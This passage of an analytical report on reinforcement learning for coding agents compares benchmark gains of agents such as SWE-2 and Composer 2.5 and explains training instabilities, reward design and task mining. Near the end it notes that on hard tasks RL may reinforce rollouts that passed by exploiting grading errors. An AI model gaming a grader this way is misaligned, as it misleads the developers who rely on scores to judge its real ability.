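| SWE-2 | Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 | 0.32 |

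The last column converts the gains to the ability scale of the Rasch model, because points are harder to gain near the top of a benchmark. Each value is the change in ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. This treats every task in a benchmark as equally difficult. The conversion is especially rough for FrontierCode, whose scores are not simple pass rates.

Pan and colleagues present SWE-1.7 as evidence against a "post-training ceiling", the idea that RL soon exhausts what a pretrained model can learn and that progress then has to come from pretraining larger models. If Kimi K2.7 Code had been close to such a ceiling, another round of RL by a different company should have added very little. The extra round added 4 to 12 points on three benchmarks, two of which other organisations had built.

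Cognition can also explain why RL might have appeared to reach a limit. Its earlier runs stalled, and the team traced this to entropy collapse, in which a model's attempts become too alike for it to learn anything new from them, and to numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights. After the team addressed both problems, training continued to improve well past the point where the earlier runs had stalled, so that plateau can't have been a limit of the pretrained model. Cognition then got further gains from Kimi K3, a stronger model that one might have expected to have less room for improvement.

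This is a good argument against the claim that either Kimi model had reached the limit of what it could learn from RL. It also fits the ScaleRL results, in which the ceiling depended on the model, the data and the recipe together, so a company with new data and a new recipe could expect a new ceiling. But it doesn't show that each further gain takes no more compute than the last. Even with diminishing returns, we would expect SWE-1.7 to beat Kimi K2.7 Code. The question is how much compute that took, which Pan and colleagues don't report.

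#### The smaller gain on Kimi K3

On the two benchmarks that Cognition used for both agents, the gain in points was roughly half as large for SWE-2 as for SWE-1.7. On the ability scale, SWE-2's gain was less than half as large on FrontierCode but slightly larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. FrontierCode is probably the better guide, because the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is already above 90%, where a few tasks make a large difference to estimated ability.

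Cognition summarises the gains as 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. Two of the four gains it lists are 4.5 points, and on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks, that is only about five tasks. FrontierCode 1.1 Main has 100 tasks, which Cognition ran three times per model. The individual gains are therefore quite uncertain, but luck is not a plausible explanation for the whole improvement, because all four are positive and SWE-2 kept a lead of about six points over Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 2.0.

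Would the gain have been larger if Cognition had only wanted a high score? The reward for SWE-2 was

R = S − λₑ × C

where S is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the rollout, and λₑ is the size of the penalty at effort level *e*. Take an illustrative penalty of 0.05 per dollar. An approach that succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of $2 earns an average reward of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. One that succeeds 64% of the time at $4 earns 0.64 − 0.20 = 0.44. RL would then favor the cheaper approach, even though it solves fewer tasks.

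Some of the training therefore went into making the agent cheaper to run. At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode while taking 58% fewer turns and costing 81% less. Its median run made the first substantive edit at step 18, compared with step 48 for SWE-1.7. Much of this improvement may come from Kimi K3, but Cognition also reports that RL raised the score K3 could reach across its whole range of costs, which a comparison of only the highest scores would not show.

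The two runs may also have used different amounts of compute. Kimi K3 has almost three times as many parameters as the model behind SWE-1.7, so each token probably took more compute to generate and train on, and the same amount of compute would have allowed less training. Without compute figures for both runs, the smaller gain is only weak evidence that RL is nearing its limits.

#### How much came from the starting model

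Replacing Kimi K2.7 Code with Kimi K3 raised the score before Cognition's RL by 14.1 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 15.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both increases are larger than what Cognition's RL added to either model on the same benchmarks. On DeepSWE, SWE-1.7 scored 37.7% and Kimi K3 scored 68.5% before Cognition trained it, so K3 accounts for about 31 of the 35 points separating SWE-1.7 from SWE-2.

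After the hundredfold increase in compute, SWE-1.6 scored 9.4% on FrontierCode 1.1 in tests by Pan and colleagues, while the unmodified Kimi K2.7 Code scored 30.1%. A user who wanted the best agent would have gained more from the newer starting model than from all the RL between SWE-1.5 and SWE-1.6.

Kimi K2.7 Code and Kimi K3 both include Moonshot's own RL, and its effect on the scores can't be separated from that of pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining matters more than RL. Cognition's successive releases also can't be treated as points on one scaling curve, because the rise on FrontierCode 1.1 from 9.4% to about 42% and then 50% involves three starting models and RL by two companies.

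SWE-2 remained well behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4 after its RL run. The run raised its score by 5.8 points over Kimi K3, its starting model, which closed about a sixth of the gap to Fable's 55.8%. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-2 scored slightly higher than Fable. More RL may further improve performance on the harder tasks, or Fable may have had a better starting model. Cognition's results are compatible with either explanation.

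### Specialisation and outside tests

An agent can also improve by adapting to its developer's harness and to what the developer considers good work. These gains help the developer's customers, but they would mislead anyone who wants to know whether RL makes agents better at programming in general.

SWE-1.7 gained almost three times as many points on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, as on SWE-bench Multilingual. Pan and colleagues write that Cognition developed its principles of good software engineering in FrontierCode and then applied them in training SWE-1.7, so some adaptation to the benchmark would be unsurprising. This explanation fits SWE-2 less well, because that model gained as much on Terminal-Bench 4 as on FrontierCode 1.1. SWE-1.7's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual may also look small because Kimi K2.7 Code already solved almost three quarters of the tasks.

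The evidence for specialisation is stronger for Composer 2.5, which beats Kimi K2.7 Code by 10.5 points on CursorBench 3.1. In Cognition's tests, it leads the same model by 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trails it by 1.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual and by 4.5 on FrontierCode 1.1. Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, said in a talk that CursorBench draws mostly on Cursor's own codebase, which the company keeps out of training (AI Engineer, *Recursive Model Improvement*, 2026). That rules out the simplest form of leakage as a reason for the CursorBench lead. However, Cursor also used the loss on its internal codebase to help choose Kimi K2.5 and to monitor its continued pretraining. Those decisions can favour models that suit Cursor's code even if none of that code enters the training data.

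Tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, suggest that Composer 2.5's ability carries over to other work. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports results on an index that combines a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and questions about codebases. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's command-line harness, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in Codex, both at very high effort. When Artificial Analysis ran Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in Cursor's harness, Composer 2.5 scored higher than both. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its faster mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus.

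These results make it implausible that Cursor merely fitted its model to CursorBench. They are weaker evidence of the gain from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5, because they mostly compare Composer 2.5 with rival models. Robinson called the improvement on Artificial Analysis's tests "pretty modest", which is somewhat at odds with an 11-point gain on Cursor's own benchmark.

After Composer 2.5, Cursor also changed its starting model. It had announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, using ten times as much total compute. In July 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) described Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two could build together. The Grok models can't extend the Composer comparison because they didn't start from Kimi K2.5.

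The DeepSWE results in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) are a useful warning about harnesses. Artificial Analysis ran version 1.0 with each developer's own harness, while Datacurve ran version 1.1 with a single simple harness for every model.

| Model | DeepSWE 1.0, developer's own harness | DeepSWE 1.1, common harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 66.1% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 67% |
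| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 59% |

The three rival models each scored about three or four points higher in the common harness, while Grok 4.5 scored nine points lower, a loss of about 12 points relative to the others. Both the benchmark version and the harness changed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of either, but a model specialized to its own harness would produce this pattern. That loss is as large as the whole gain from SWE-1.5 to SWE-1.6, which Cognition measured in its own harness. The SWE-1.6 comparison is still fair because both agents used Cognition's harness. However, nobody seems to have published scores for both in a common harness, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain there.

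Grok 4.6's standing also varies by benchmark. In August it took first place on CursorBench 3.2 with 70.8%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 70.5%, according to a post by Elon Musk quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). By then SpaceX, which makes Grok, owned CursorBench. In results Cognition published the next month, Grok 4.6 was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 and more than 35 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition competes with SpaceX, but it also listed a poor Terminal-Bench 4 score for its own agent.

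### Progress within a single run

Comparing scores from checkpoints of a single run avoids many of these difficulties, because the starting model stays the same and the recipe usually changes little. For example, one SWE-1.6 run at Cognition raised the share of tasks solved on an internal evaluation from 52% to 68%, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which summarises a talk by Silas Alberti, who leads research at the company. The summary gets some model names wrong, writing "Sweep" for SWE, so its figures deserve less confidence than those in Cognition's own posts.

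Sixteen points is a large gain for one run, but the model also learned to use more thinking tokens, from an average of 4,000 to about 8,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation on each task, which users pay for every time they run the agent. Some of the extra tokens were probably unnecessary, since Choudhury and colleagues reached a similar solve rate with their penalty on long rollouts.

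Some attempts at the run collapsed after about 200 steps. When the team fixed the cause and restarted, the new run followed almost the same path up to the old point of collapse and then kept improving. An outsider who saw only the earlier attempt could easily have mistaken the collapse for the limit of what RL could do. The close match between the attempts also suggests that progress over those steps depended little on chance.

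Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports gains over a longer stretch of RL training. The company pretrained its own trillion-parameter model, with about 35 billion parameters active for each token, then used RL to train separate specialists for science and mathematics, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. The report plots the coding specialist's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified during training and describes the gains in its RL runs as log-linear over many thousands of steps.

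Unlike Cognition's run, Microsoft's shows how far RL can improve a model that has had no earlier RL. The model had seen no reasoning traces before RL, and Microsoft did not train it to imitate other developers' models. Early gains should therefore be easier than for Kimi K3. However, Microsoft's results are less ambiguous than Cognition's in one respect, because the starting score does not include gains from another company's RL.

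A log-linear curve over thousands of steps shows that improvement can continue for a long time but, as with the ScaleRL curves, a straight stretch doesn't rule out a nearby ceiling. Steps are also an imperfect measure of compute, because if rollouts grow longer as the model learns, as they did at Cognition, later steps use more compute than earlier ones. For example, if the first 1,000 steps use 8,000 tokens per rollout and the next 9,000 use 16,000, a tenfold increase in steps is a 19-fold increase in tokens. A gain of ten points per tenfold increase in steps would then be 7.8 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

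The model may also have memorised some of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. They are public, and Microsoft's pretraining data included public code from GitHub, although the company says it removed common benchmark data. Memorised answers could raise scores along the whole curve, or make it steeper if RL taught the model to use what it remembered. Microsoft also merged its specialists into one released model, which scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro. That is a respectable result on a different benchmark, but a single score can't show how fast performance improved during RL.

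### What companies disclose about RL compute

Companies describe the size of their RL runs in units that are almost impossible to compare. Cursor gave the size of Composer 1.5's RL run as a multiple of its previous RL and compared it with pretraining. Cognition gave an order of magnitude for SWE-1.6 and mentioned thousands of GB200 chips, but not how long it used them. For SWE-2, it said only that it had tripled the number of environments. Microsoft reports the number of steps. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5's RL covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, with rollouts that could last many hours and learning spread across tens of thousands of GPUs. These figures indicate a very large run but aren't enough to calculate its compute.

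The best-known figures for RL compute, OpenAI's tenfold increase for o3 and the estimate of 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1, are for models from the first half of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead most of the coding benchmarks, seem to have published nothing comparable for their 2026 models. The public evidence on how much models gain from more RL compute therefore comes mainly from smaller developers, who often build on other developers' models and may have had easier gains to make.

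Figures for total compute can be especially misleading about RL because they also include pretraining. Cursor's plan for a model with ten times the total compute includes pretraining from scratch, which it had not previously had to do. Suppose a company used 50 units of compute on pretraining and 50 on RL for one model, then 900 and 100 for the next. Total compute would rise tenfold while RL compute only doubled, so a large improvement in the new model would be weak evidence about RL.

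Companies may also count different things as RL compute. In his talk, Robinson listed many uses for Cursor's GPUs besides the main training run, including generating tasks, running the models that judge rollouts, testing checkpoints, and side experiments. Some of this work is necessary for RL, and a company that includes it will report a much larger figure than one that counts only rollouts and weight updates.

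Researchers plotting a scaling curve need the compute used in the run they plot. A company deciding whether a gain was worth its cost should also include the collapsed runs and the experiments that led to the final recipe. For example, a curve for the finished SWE-1.6 would leave out Cognition's collapsed runs, even though the company paid for them.

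## Why long training runs stall and what extends them

A long RL run can stop improving or collapse while the model still has plenty to learn, often for technical reasons. The model's attempts may have become too alike, the software that generates rollouts may give different results from the software that trains on them, or one score at the end of a very long rollout may give too little guidance. More compute alone doesn't fix these problems, and some faults in a training recipe only show up in long runs. Developers have found fixes for most of these problems, but they usually introduce the fixes and the extra compute together, which makes it hard to measure what the compute contributed.

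### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives 99% to one of them has an entropy of 0.06. RL tends to lower entropy because it makes whatever succeeded more likely. If entropy falls too far, the rollouts in a group take nearly the same path and get the same score. Every advantage is then zero, so further training changes almost nothing.

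*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from RL training, describes an extreme case in which a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on about 280 SWE-bench tasks using plain GRPO, with no safeguard against falling entropy. Reward climbed at first, but entropy then fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in thirty steps, and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. The tasks were so hard for the model that RL had almost no successes to reinforce.

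Pan and colleagues use an example with three tokens to explain how penalising failures can sharpen a distribution. Suppose the model gives the tokens probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, samples the third, and fails the task with an advantage of −1. The update acts on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The gradient of ln *p*₃ with respect to the three logits is (−*p*₁, −*p*₂, *p*₁ + *p*₂). Multiplying it by −1 gives the changes below, using a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training.

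| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +0.70 | 78.3% |
| 2 | 29% | +0.29 | 21.5% |
| 3 | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The third token becomes less likely, as intended. But the first token also becomes more likely relative to the second, although the rollout contained no evidence that it was better. Entropy falls from 0.65 to 0.54. The update would have had the opposite effect if the rollout had succeeded, so the argument holds only if rare tokens mostly lead to failure. Pan and colleagues think they do, because rare tokens often appear in rollouts that have already gone wrong. Rare tokens also add up, since a rollout of 10,000 tokens contains about a hundred of them if they make up 1% of choices.

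Top-p sampling prevents this by never choosing the least likely tokens. At each position, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and samples only from those. In the example, the first two tokens reach a 97% threshold, so the model never picks the third and RL never penalises it. Pan and colleagues found that this greatly delayed entropy collapse, which can make reward level off within a few hundred steps. According to ZenML, entropy barely declined in the run that produced SWE-1.7. The drawback is that the model can't discover when a very unlikely token would have been a good choice.

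Microsoft AI also used top-p sampling. Its recipe, like many others, caps how far a token's probability can rise relative to its value when the model wrote the rollout. At a cap of 2.5, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 2.5%, while one at 70% can reach 100%, so the cap mostly holds back rare tokens. During the run, the software raises the cap by 0.25 at each step when entropy is below a target of 0.3, up to a maximum of 5, and lowers it when entropy is above the target. Adjusting the cap this way worked better than adding a reward for entropy.

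A model's outputs can also lose variety during SFT, before RL begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu applied GRPO to versions of a 3-billion-parameter coding model trained with between one and nearly six passes of SFT. The best pass@10 reached during RL fell from 80.6% to 48.1% as SFT grew longer, and versions with a higher pass@1 before RL tended to do worse after it. A developer who starts RL from the highest-scoring version could therefore be choosing the worst one. Aphale and Liu suggest checking entropy first, which requires no RL.

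### When two copies of the model disagree

An RL system keeps one copy of the model for generating rollouts and another for training. With the same weights, both should give a token the same probability, but the probabilities differ because the copies run on different software and often at different numerical precision. Baronio and colleagues generate rollouts in NVFP4, a four-bit number format that is two to three times as fast as the 8-bit and 16-bit formats but widens this difference. The training software then adjusts probabilities that don't match the ones used to choose the tokens, and small errors can accumulate over many updates.

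*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. A router in these models sends each token through a few groups of weights, called experts. Microsoft AI's model uses 8 of 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. If the router's eighth and ninth choices are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them, so the token passes through different weights in the two copies.

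The standard remedy is routing replay. The generating software records which experts it used for each token, and the training software reuses them, recalculating only how much each contributes. Cursor replaces a recorded expert if the training copy's router scores it as implausible, which reduced the largest mismatches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter approach that freezes the router's weights throughout RL and runs the most sensitive parts of both copies in 32-bit precision.

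Developers correct for the remaining differences with importance weights, the ratios of new to old probability that are also used to correct for staleness. This works badly when a ratio is extreme. A token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 5% would get a weight of 50, and a few such tokens could dominate the update. Microsoft AI traced sudden spikes in the size of its updates to tokens like these and now ignores any with a ratio above 50. It also found that, with top-p sampling, training diverged within a few steps unless the training software excluded the same tokens as the generating software.

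These measures can make the mismatch quite small. *OriGent* (2026) trained an agent for hardware engineering with routing replay and frozen routers. A median of 0.63% of its tokens had ratios outside 0.8 to 1.25, which is still about 315 tokens in a rollout of 50,000.

Reducing the mismatch doesn't always improve learning, though. In *Relax* (2026), routing replay cut it by about 38% in two training systems, but reward followed the same curve with and without replay. The mismatch in those runs was probably too small to cause trouble over the period tested. Trouble can take time to appear. When Cursor used a faster, approximate form of division to convert numbers to NVFP4, training diverged after roughly a hundred steps, although the same shortcut has never caused a problem in an 8-bit format.

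Going back to an earlier checkpoint may not fix a run that has collapsed. Microsoft AI found that the weights were often damaged many steps before the score dropped. Instead, the company collected about a million successful rollouts from the run, used them to train a model that had not had RL with SFT, and restarted RL from there. Rollouts from several late checkpoints worked better than rollouts from only the last one, perhaps because they were more varied.

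### Staleness and the balance of GPUs

Baronio and colleagues treat the two pools of GPUs in an asynchronous run, one generating rollouts and the other updating weights, as a pipeline with two stages. If generation is faster, finished rollouts pile up, and if training is faster, the training GPUs sit idle. The two stages take equal time when

n_train / n_gen = (1 + r) × s_gen / s_train

- n_gen and n_train are the numbers of GPUs in the two stages.
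- s_gen is the number of tokens each generating GPU writes per second.
- s_train is the number of tokens each training GPU processes per second.
- r is the number of new input tokens, such as tool output, for each token the model writes.

Suppose each generating GPU writes 1,000 tokens a second, each training GPU processes 8,000, and r is 1. The ratio is then 2 × 1,000/8,000, or 0.25, so a company with 1,000 GPUs should use 800 for generation and 200 for training.

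Average staleness is roughly c × n_gen/B, where c is the number of rollouts in progress on each generating GPU, n_gen is the number of those GPUs, and B is the number of rollouts used in each update. With 8 rollouts on each of 800 GPUs and 1,600 per update, average staleness is 8 × 800/1,600, or 4 updates. But a rollout five times as long as the average, generated at the same speed, would be about 20 updates old when it was used. Long rollouts usually come from hard tasks, so the tasks the model still has the most to learn from tend to produce the most outdated data.

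A developer can discard old rollouts, but a strict age limit would remove many of the hard tasks. Microsoft AI accepts rollouts up to 40 updates old, and it lowered the learning rate slightly when it increased the maximum length. Cursor, like PipelineRL, sends out new weights during a rollout, so at least the later tokens come from a recent version of the model.

According to ZenML's summary of the talk by Cognition's Silas Alberti, the company's early algorithms tolerated almost no staleness. Later ones tolerated much more, which let Cognition keep its generating GPUs fully busy. A better algorithm can therefore also get more training from the same hardware.

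### Guidance during long rollouts

The hints that Cursor used to train Composer 2.5 give more specific guidance than one score for a whole rollout. For example, the model might give a 60% probability to a tool that doesn't exist and 30% to the right one, but 5% and 90% when a hint in its context lists the available tools. Training then moves the probabilities it gives without the hint towards those it gives with the hint.

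Cursor used hints alongside the usual reward and also applied them to coding style and communication. Hints should work best for mistakes that are easy to spot and describe. A poor design decision that causes trouble 200 turns later is much harder to correct with a short hint. Cursor hasn't published a comparison of the same run with and without hints, so it's unknown how much they contributed to Composer 2.5's score.

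*SWE-MILE* (2026) does include such a comparison for another approach, which gives an agent partial credit for milestones such as finding the right file or making a failing test pass. With the full method, the agent scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 39.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Removing all milestone credit lowered the scores more than any other change the team tested, and the agent took more turns. Credit for changes in test results mattered more than credit for finding files.

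When a task is too long for the context window, Cursor's self-summarisation can produce several summaries in one rollout. Every token in the rollout, including the summaries, gets the same final reward, so training tends to reinforce summaries that keep the important facts and discourage those that omit something essential. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than asking a model to summarise with a separate prompt. The model still has to learn what belongs in a summary from a single score, which may arrive long after it wrote the summary.

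### GRPO or a critic

Another way to get more information from each rollout is to bring back the critic, the second network in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that GRPO removed. The critic predicts the eventual reward at every point in a rollout. If it predicts a 20% chance of success before the agent opens a file and 50% afterwards, opening the file can earn credit of +0.30 even if the agent later fails. The critic takes extra compute, and its predictions can be wrong.

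*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs at the data company Scale AI. Most runs used small simulated control tasks, but 96 trained language models on mathematics or on multi-turn tasks in a terminal. The runs varied in batch size (the number of rollouts per update) and in how heavily PPO relied on its critic.

They explain the trade-off with a formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

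expected agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the batch size, ν is the amount of noise, and c is the agreement without noise. A critic lowers ν, but its errors lower c. In a made-up example, PPO has c = 0.80 and ν = 1,000, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 4,000. At a batch size of 100, agreement is 0.24 for PPO and 0.15 for GRPO. At 10,000, it is 0.76 for PPO and 0.80 for GRPO, because a larger batch averages out noise but not the critic's errors.

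The language-model runs followed this pattern.

| Tasks | Batch sizes where PPO led | PPO's lead | Batch sizes where GRPO tied or led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 3B model | 4 and 16 | 1.9 to 2.7 points | 1,024 and 4,096 |
| Terminal tasks, 4B model | 128 and 512 | up to 5.9 points | 2,048 |

The best algorithm also depends on the compute budget. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. These figures exclude the processor time for running the terminals, which grows with the number of rollouts. Including it would increase PPO's advantage at small budgets.

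A company that can run thousands of rollouts per update may therefore lose little by using GRPO. However, GRPO needed larger batches on longer tasks. In one control problem, it needed a batch size of 4 to overtake the PPO version that relied most on its critic when each attempt had 5 actions, and 65,536 when each had 200. If coding agents behave similarly, a batch large enough for short bug fixes may be much too small for tasks that take hours.

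*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method with a critic and one rollout per task consistently beat GRPO on coding and reasoning. That finding fits these results because, as Wei and colleagues note, the method used batches of only 128. Their own terminal results are less certain than their mathematics results because they trained each terminal configuration once, for 200 steps, and always started with the same small model.

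### Penalties for cost and length

Developers also have to stop rollouts from growing longer without becoming more useful. The reward for SWE-2, R = S − λₑ × C, uses a different penalty λₑ for each effort setting. The table uses made-up figures to compare the average reward for three ways of working under three penalties per dollar.

| Cost per attempt | Success rate | Low effort (λ = 0.20) | Medium effort (λ = 0.05) | High effort (λ = 0.01) |
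|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | **0.20** | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| $2 | 50% | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.48 |
| $4 | 56% | −0.24 | 0.36 | **0.52** |

Each penalty favours a different way of working, so one run can train all three effort levels. A single penalty of 0.05 would push them all towards the $2 approach. Cognition sets each penalty, λ, to match how much the starting model's success rate rises per extra dollar at that effort level. Spending slightly more or less then brings almost no extra reward, so the model has to perform better at a given cost to gain much. If costs fall while the success rate stays flat, someone watching only the success rate could think the run has plateaued.

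A penalty on time or length can hold a model back if it comes too early. When Cognition trained its bug-finding model, SWE-check, for speed and ability together from the start, the model collapsed into shallow behaviour. Training for ability first and adding the time penalty later worked better. Cursor and Microsoft AI use gentler penalties for hard tasks. Cursor's rises more slowly as a rollout gets longer, and Microsoft AI's is proportional to the model's success rate on the task. With Microsoft AI's usual settings, a rollout that uses half the permitted length loses 0.10 if the model solves the task 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 if it solves it 10% of the time.

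Differences in length can also distort the update. Suppose one rollout succeeds in 10,000 tokens and scores 1, while another fails after 40,000 and scores 0. If training subtracts their average score of 0.5 and counts every token equally, the update raises the probability of 10,000 tokens and lowers that of 40,000 with the same strength. Cognition instead subtracts an average weighted by length, here 10,000/50,000, or 0.2. Each token in the successful rollout then gets +0.8 and each token in the failed one gets −0.2, so the two totals cancel. Cognition has used this baseline since SWE-1.6 and reports that it makes training much more stable.

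### What a stalled run can show

Many faults can end a run early, so a plateau in one run is weak evidence that RL has reached its limit. In the SWE-1.6 runs that collapsed and later retraced their curve, successive repairs extended training from about 200 steps to 300 and then further. The repairs made hardly any difference at the old stopping point and only helped with more training.

This makes it impossible to divide the gain neatly between repairs and compute. Take some made-up scores:

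| Recipe | After 200 steps | After 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | collapsed |
| Repaired | 60% | 66% |

Training for 400 more steps adds six points with the repaired recipe and none with the original. At 200 steps, the two recipes score the same. A company that publishes only the original recipe's score at 200 steps and the repaired recipe's final score shows that the combination of repair and extra training worked. To show what the extra compute contributed, it would also need to publish the repaired recipe's score at 200 steps.

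Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) is a recent example with the same problem. SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 were both trained from Kimi K3, and SWE-2 scored only about six points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1. On the newer FrontierCode 2.0, SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% and SWE-2 scored 24.1%, so RL could improve Kimi K3 further than it had in SWE-2. Cognition says that swings in rollout length had often destabilised its earlier training, and that controlling them allowed much longer runs, in which scores on held-out tasks rose steadily for many days. But it also added tasks in science, cybersecurity and performance engineering, and it credits the improvement to the data and the training recipe together.

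Microsoft AI found that mixing mathematics and science problems into its software training made the run more stable and also improved the model's software engineering. Broader training data may therefore extend a run as well as widen the model's range of skills.

Experiments that change only the recipe are rare on software tasks, but they suggest the recipe can have a large effect. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), RL on the SWE-Master agent collapsed when the training software ignored rollouts that reached the length limit. Training was stable when the software forced the agent to submit its work and adjusted the reward according to how the rollout ended. Cursor tried ignoring overlong rollouts at small scale and found no benefit, though it reported no collapse.

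For agents, the terminal experiments by Wei and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of the training recipe from those of compute, because they report scores and GPU-hours for both methods at several batch sizes. PPO's nearly fourfold saving in GPU-hours at small batches is as large as many increases in compute, but it disappeared at the largest batch size. A fix that helps in a small test may therefore add little to a company's full-scale run, and a short test would miss faults that take hundreds of steps to appear.

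## Tasks and graders as limits on further RL

A stable training run can still run out of useful tasks. Partway through the RL run for Composer 2.5, the model was solving most of its training problems. A model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so Cursor began selecting harder problems and creating new ones during the run. But harder tasks make grading errors more damaging. When real successes are rare, a larger share of the rollouts that RL reinforces may have passed by exploiting those errors.

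### Mining tasks from old code changes

Training tasks, like those in SWE-bench, usually come from the public history of open-source projects on GitHub. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) collects such tasks automatically in 20 programming languages. An agent works out how to install each project and run its tests. The pipeline then runs all the tests with and without the fix, and keeps the task only if the fix makes at least one failing test pass. Finally, three language models read the bug report, and any one of them can reject it as unclear.

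| Stage | Pull requests left | Projects left |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to a bug report or request | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Project passes basic filters | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Project installs and the fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Report is clear enough | 32,079 | 3,617 |

Only about one pull request in 920 became a task, but more computation could raise that yield. The team gave the installation agent one attempt per project, and it succeeded on about a fifth of them. In a separate test on 103 projects, the best setup succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. The team also had a model write task descriptions for pull requests with no linked report, which produced more than 120,000 further tasks.

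The tasks are mostly small but not easy. The median fix changes 34 lines, and only about a tenth change more than 181, the median for CursorBench. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of seven models, solved 25% of a sample of 300. Some of the failures came from faulty tasks that required specific names without stating them, as some tasks in SWE-bench Verified do. The clarity check misses many faults. With the team's chosen instructions, a single judge caught only about a tenth of the reports people had marked as unclear, although three judges should catch more. Each task also has to fit in one container, which rules out software that needs several services or an external database.

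### Deleting a feature and asking for it back

Cursor creates some of its harder training tasks by deleting features. An agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests and removes the code for one feature, so that the feature's tests fail but everything else still works. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests serve as the grader. They check what the code does, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the original version.

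This method can produce tasks that no current model can solve, because a working solution and its tests existed before the deletion. Cursor can also make the tasks harder by deleting more. But the method only works for features with good tests, and it gives models no practice in deciding what to build.

Another option is to plant bugs. Kourabi and Patel describe a system called SWE-smith, which asks a model to introduce subtle errors, removes loops or swaps branches mechanically, undoes past fixes, and combines small bugs into larger ones. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one existing test fail. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) argues that such methods still depend on existing GitHub projects, which limits the number and variety of tasks they can produce. In his talk at AI Engineer, Robinson described a version of feature deletion that avoids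 this dependence, in which Cursor generates a complex application and then deletes part of it.

Companies are expanding their task collections quickly but rarely give totals. Cursor increased its synthetic tasks 25-fold for Composer 2.5, and Cognition tripled its environments for SWE-2, but neither said how many it started with. For comparison, Together AI trained its 2025 model DeepSWE on about 4,500 tasks, and Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model.

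A big run can use up even a large collection of tasks quickly. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes large runs at the Chinese company Xiaomi that mixed coding with other subjects and used 1,568 tasks per update. If those were all coding tasks and the developer used each one once, the 32,079 tasks in *SWE-rebench V2* would last about 20 updates. Adding the other 120,000 tasks would extend that to about 97. Reusing tasks would make them last longer, but only until the model reliably solved them.

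### What environments cost and who buys them

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that sold RL environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Developers train agents to operate a browser on copies of websites, which often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Coding environments were in the greatest demand, but Kourabi and Patel give no price for them. They believe companies were buying failed start-ups to get private code for building more coding environments.

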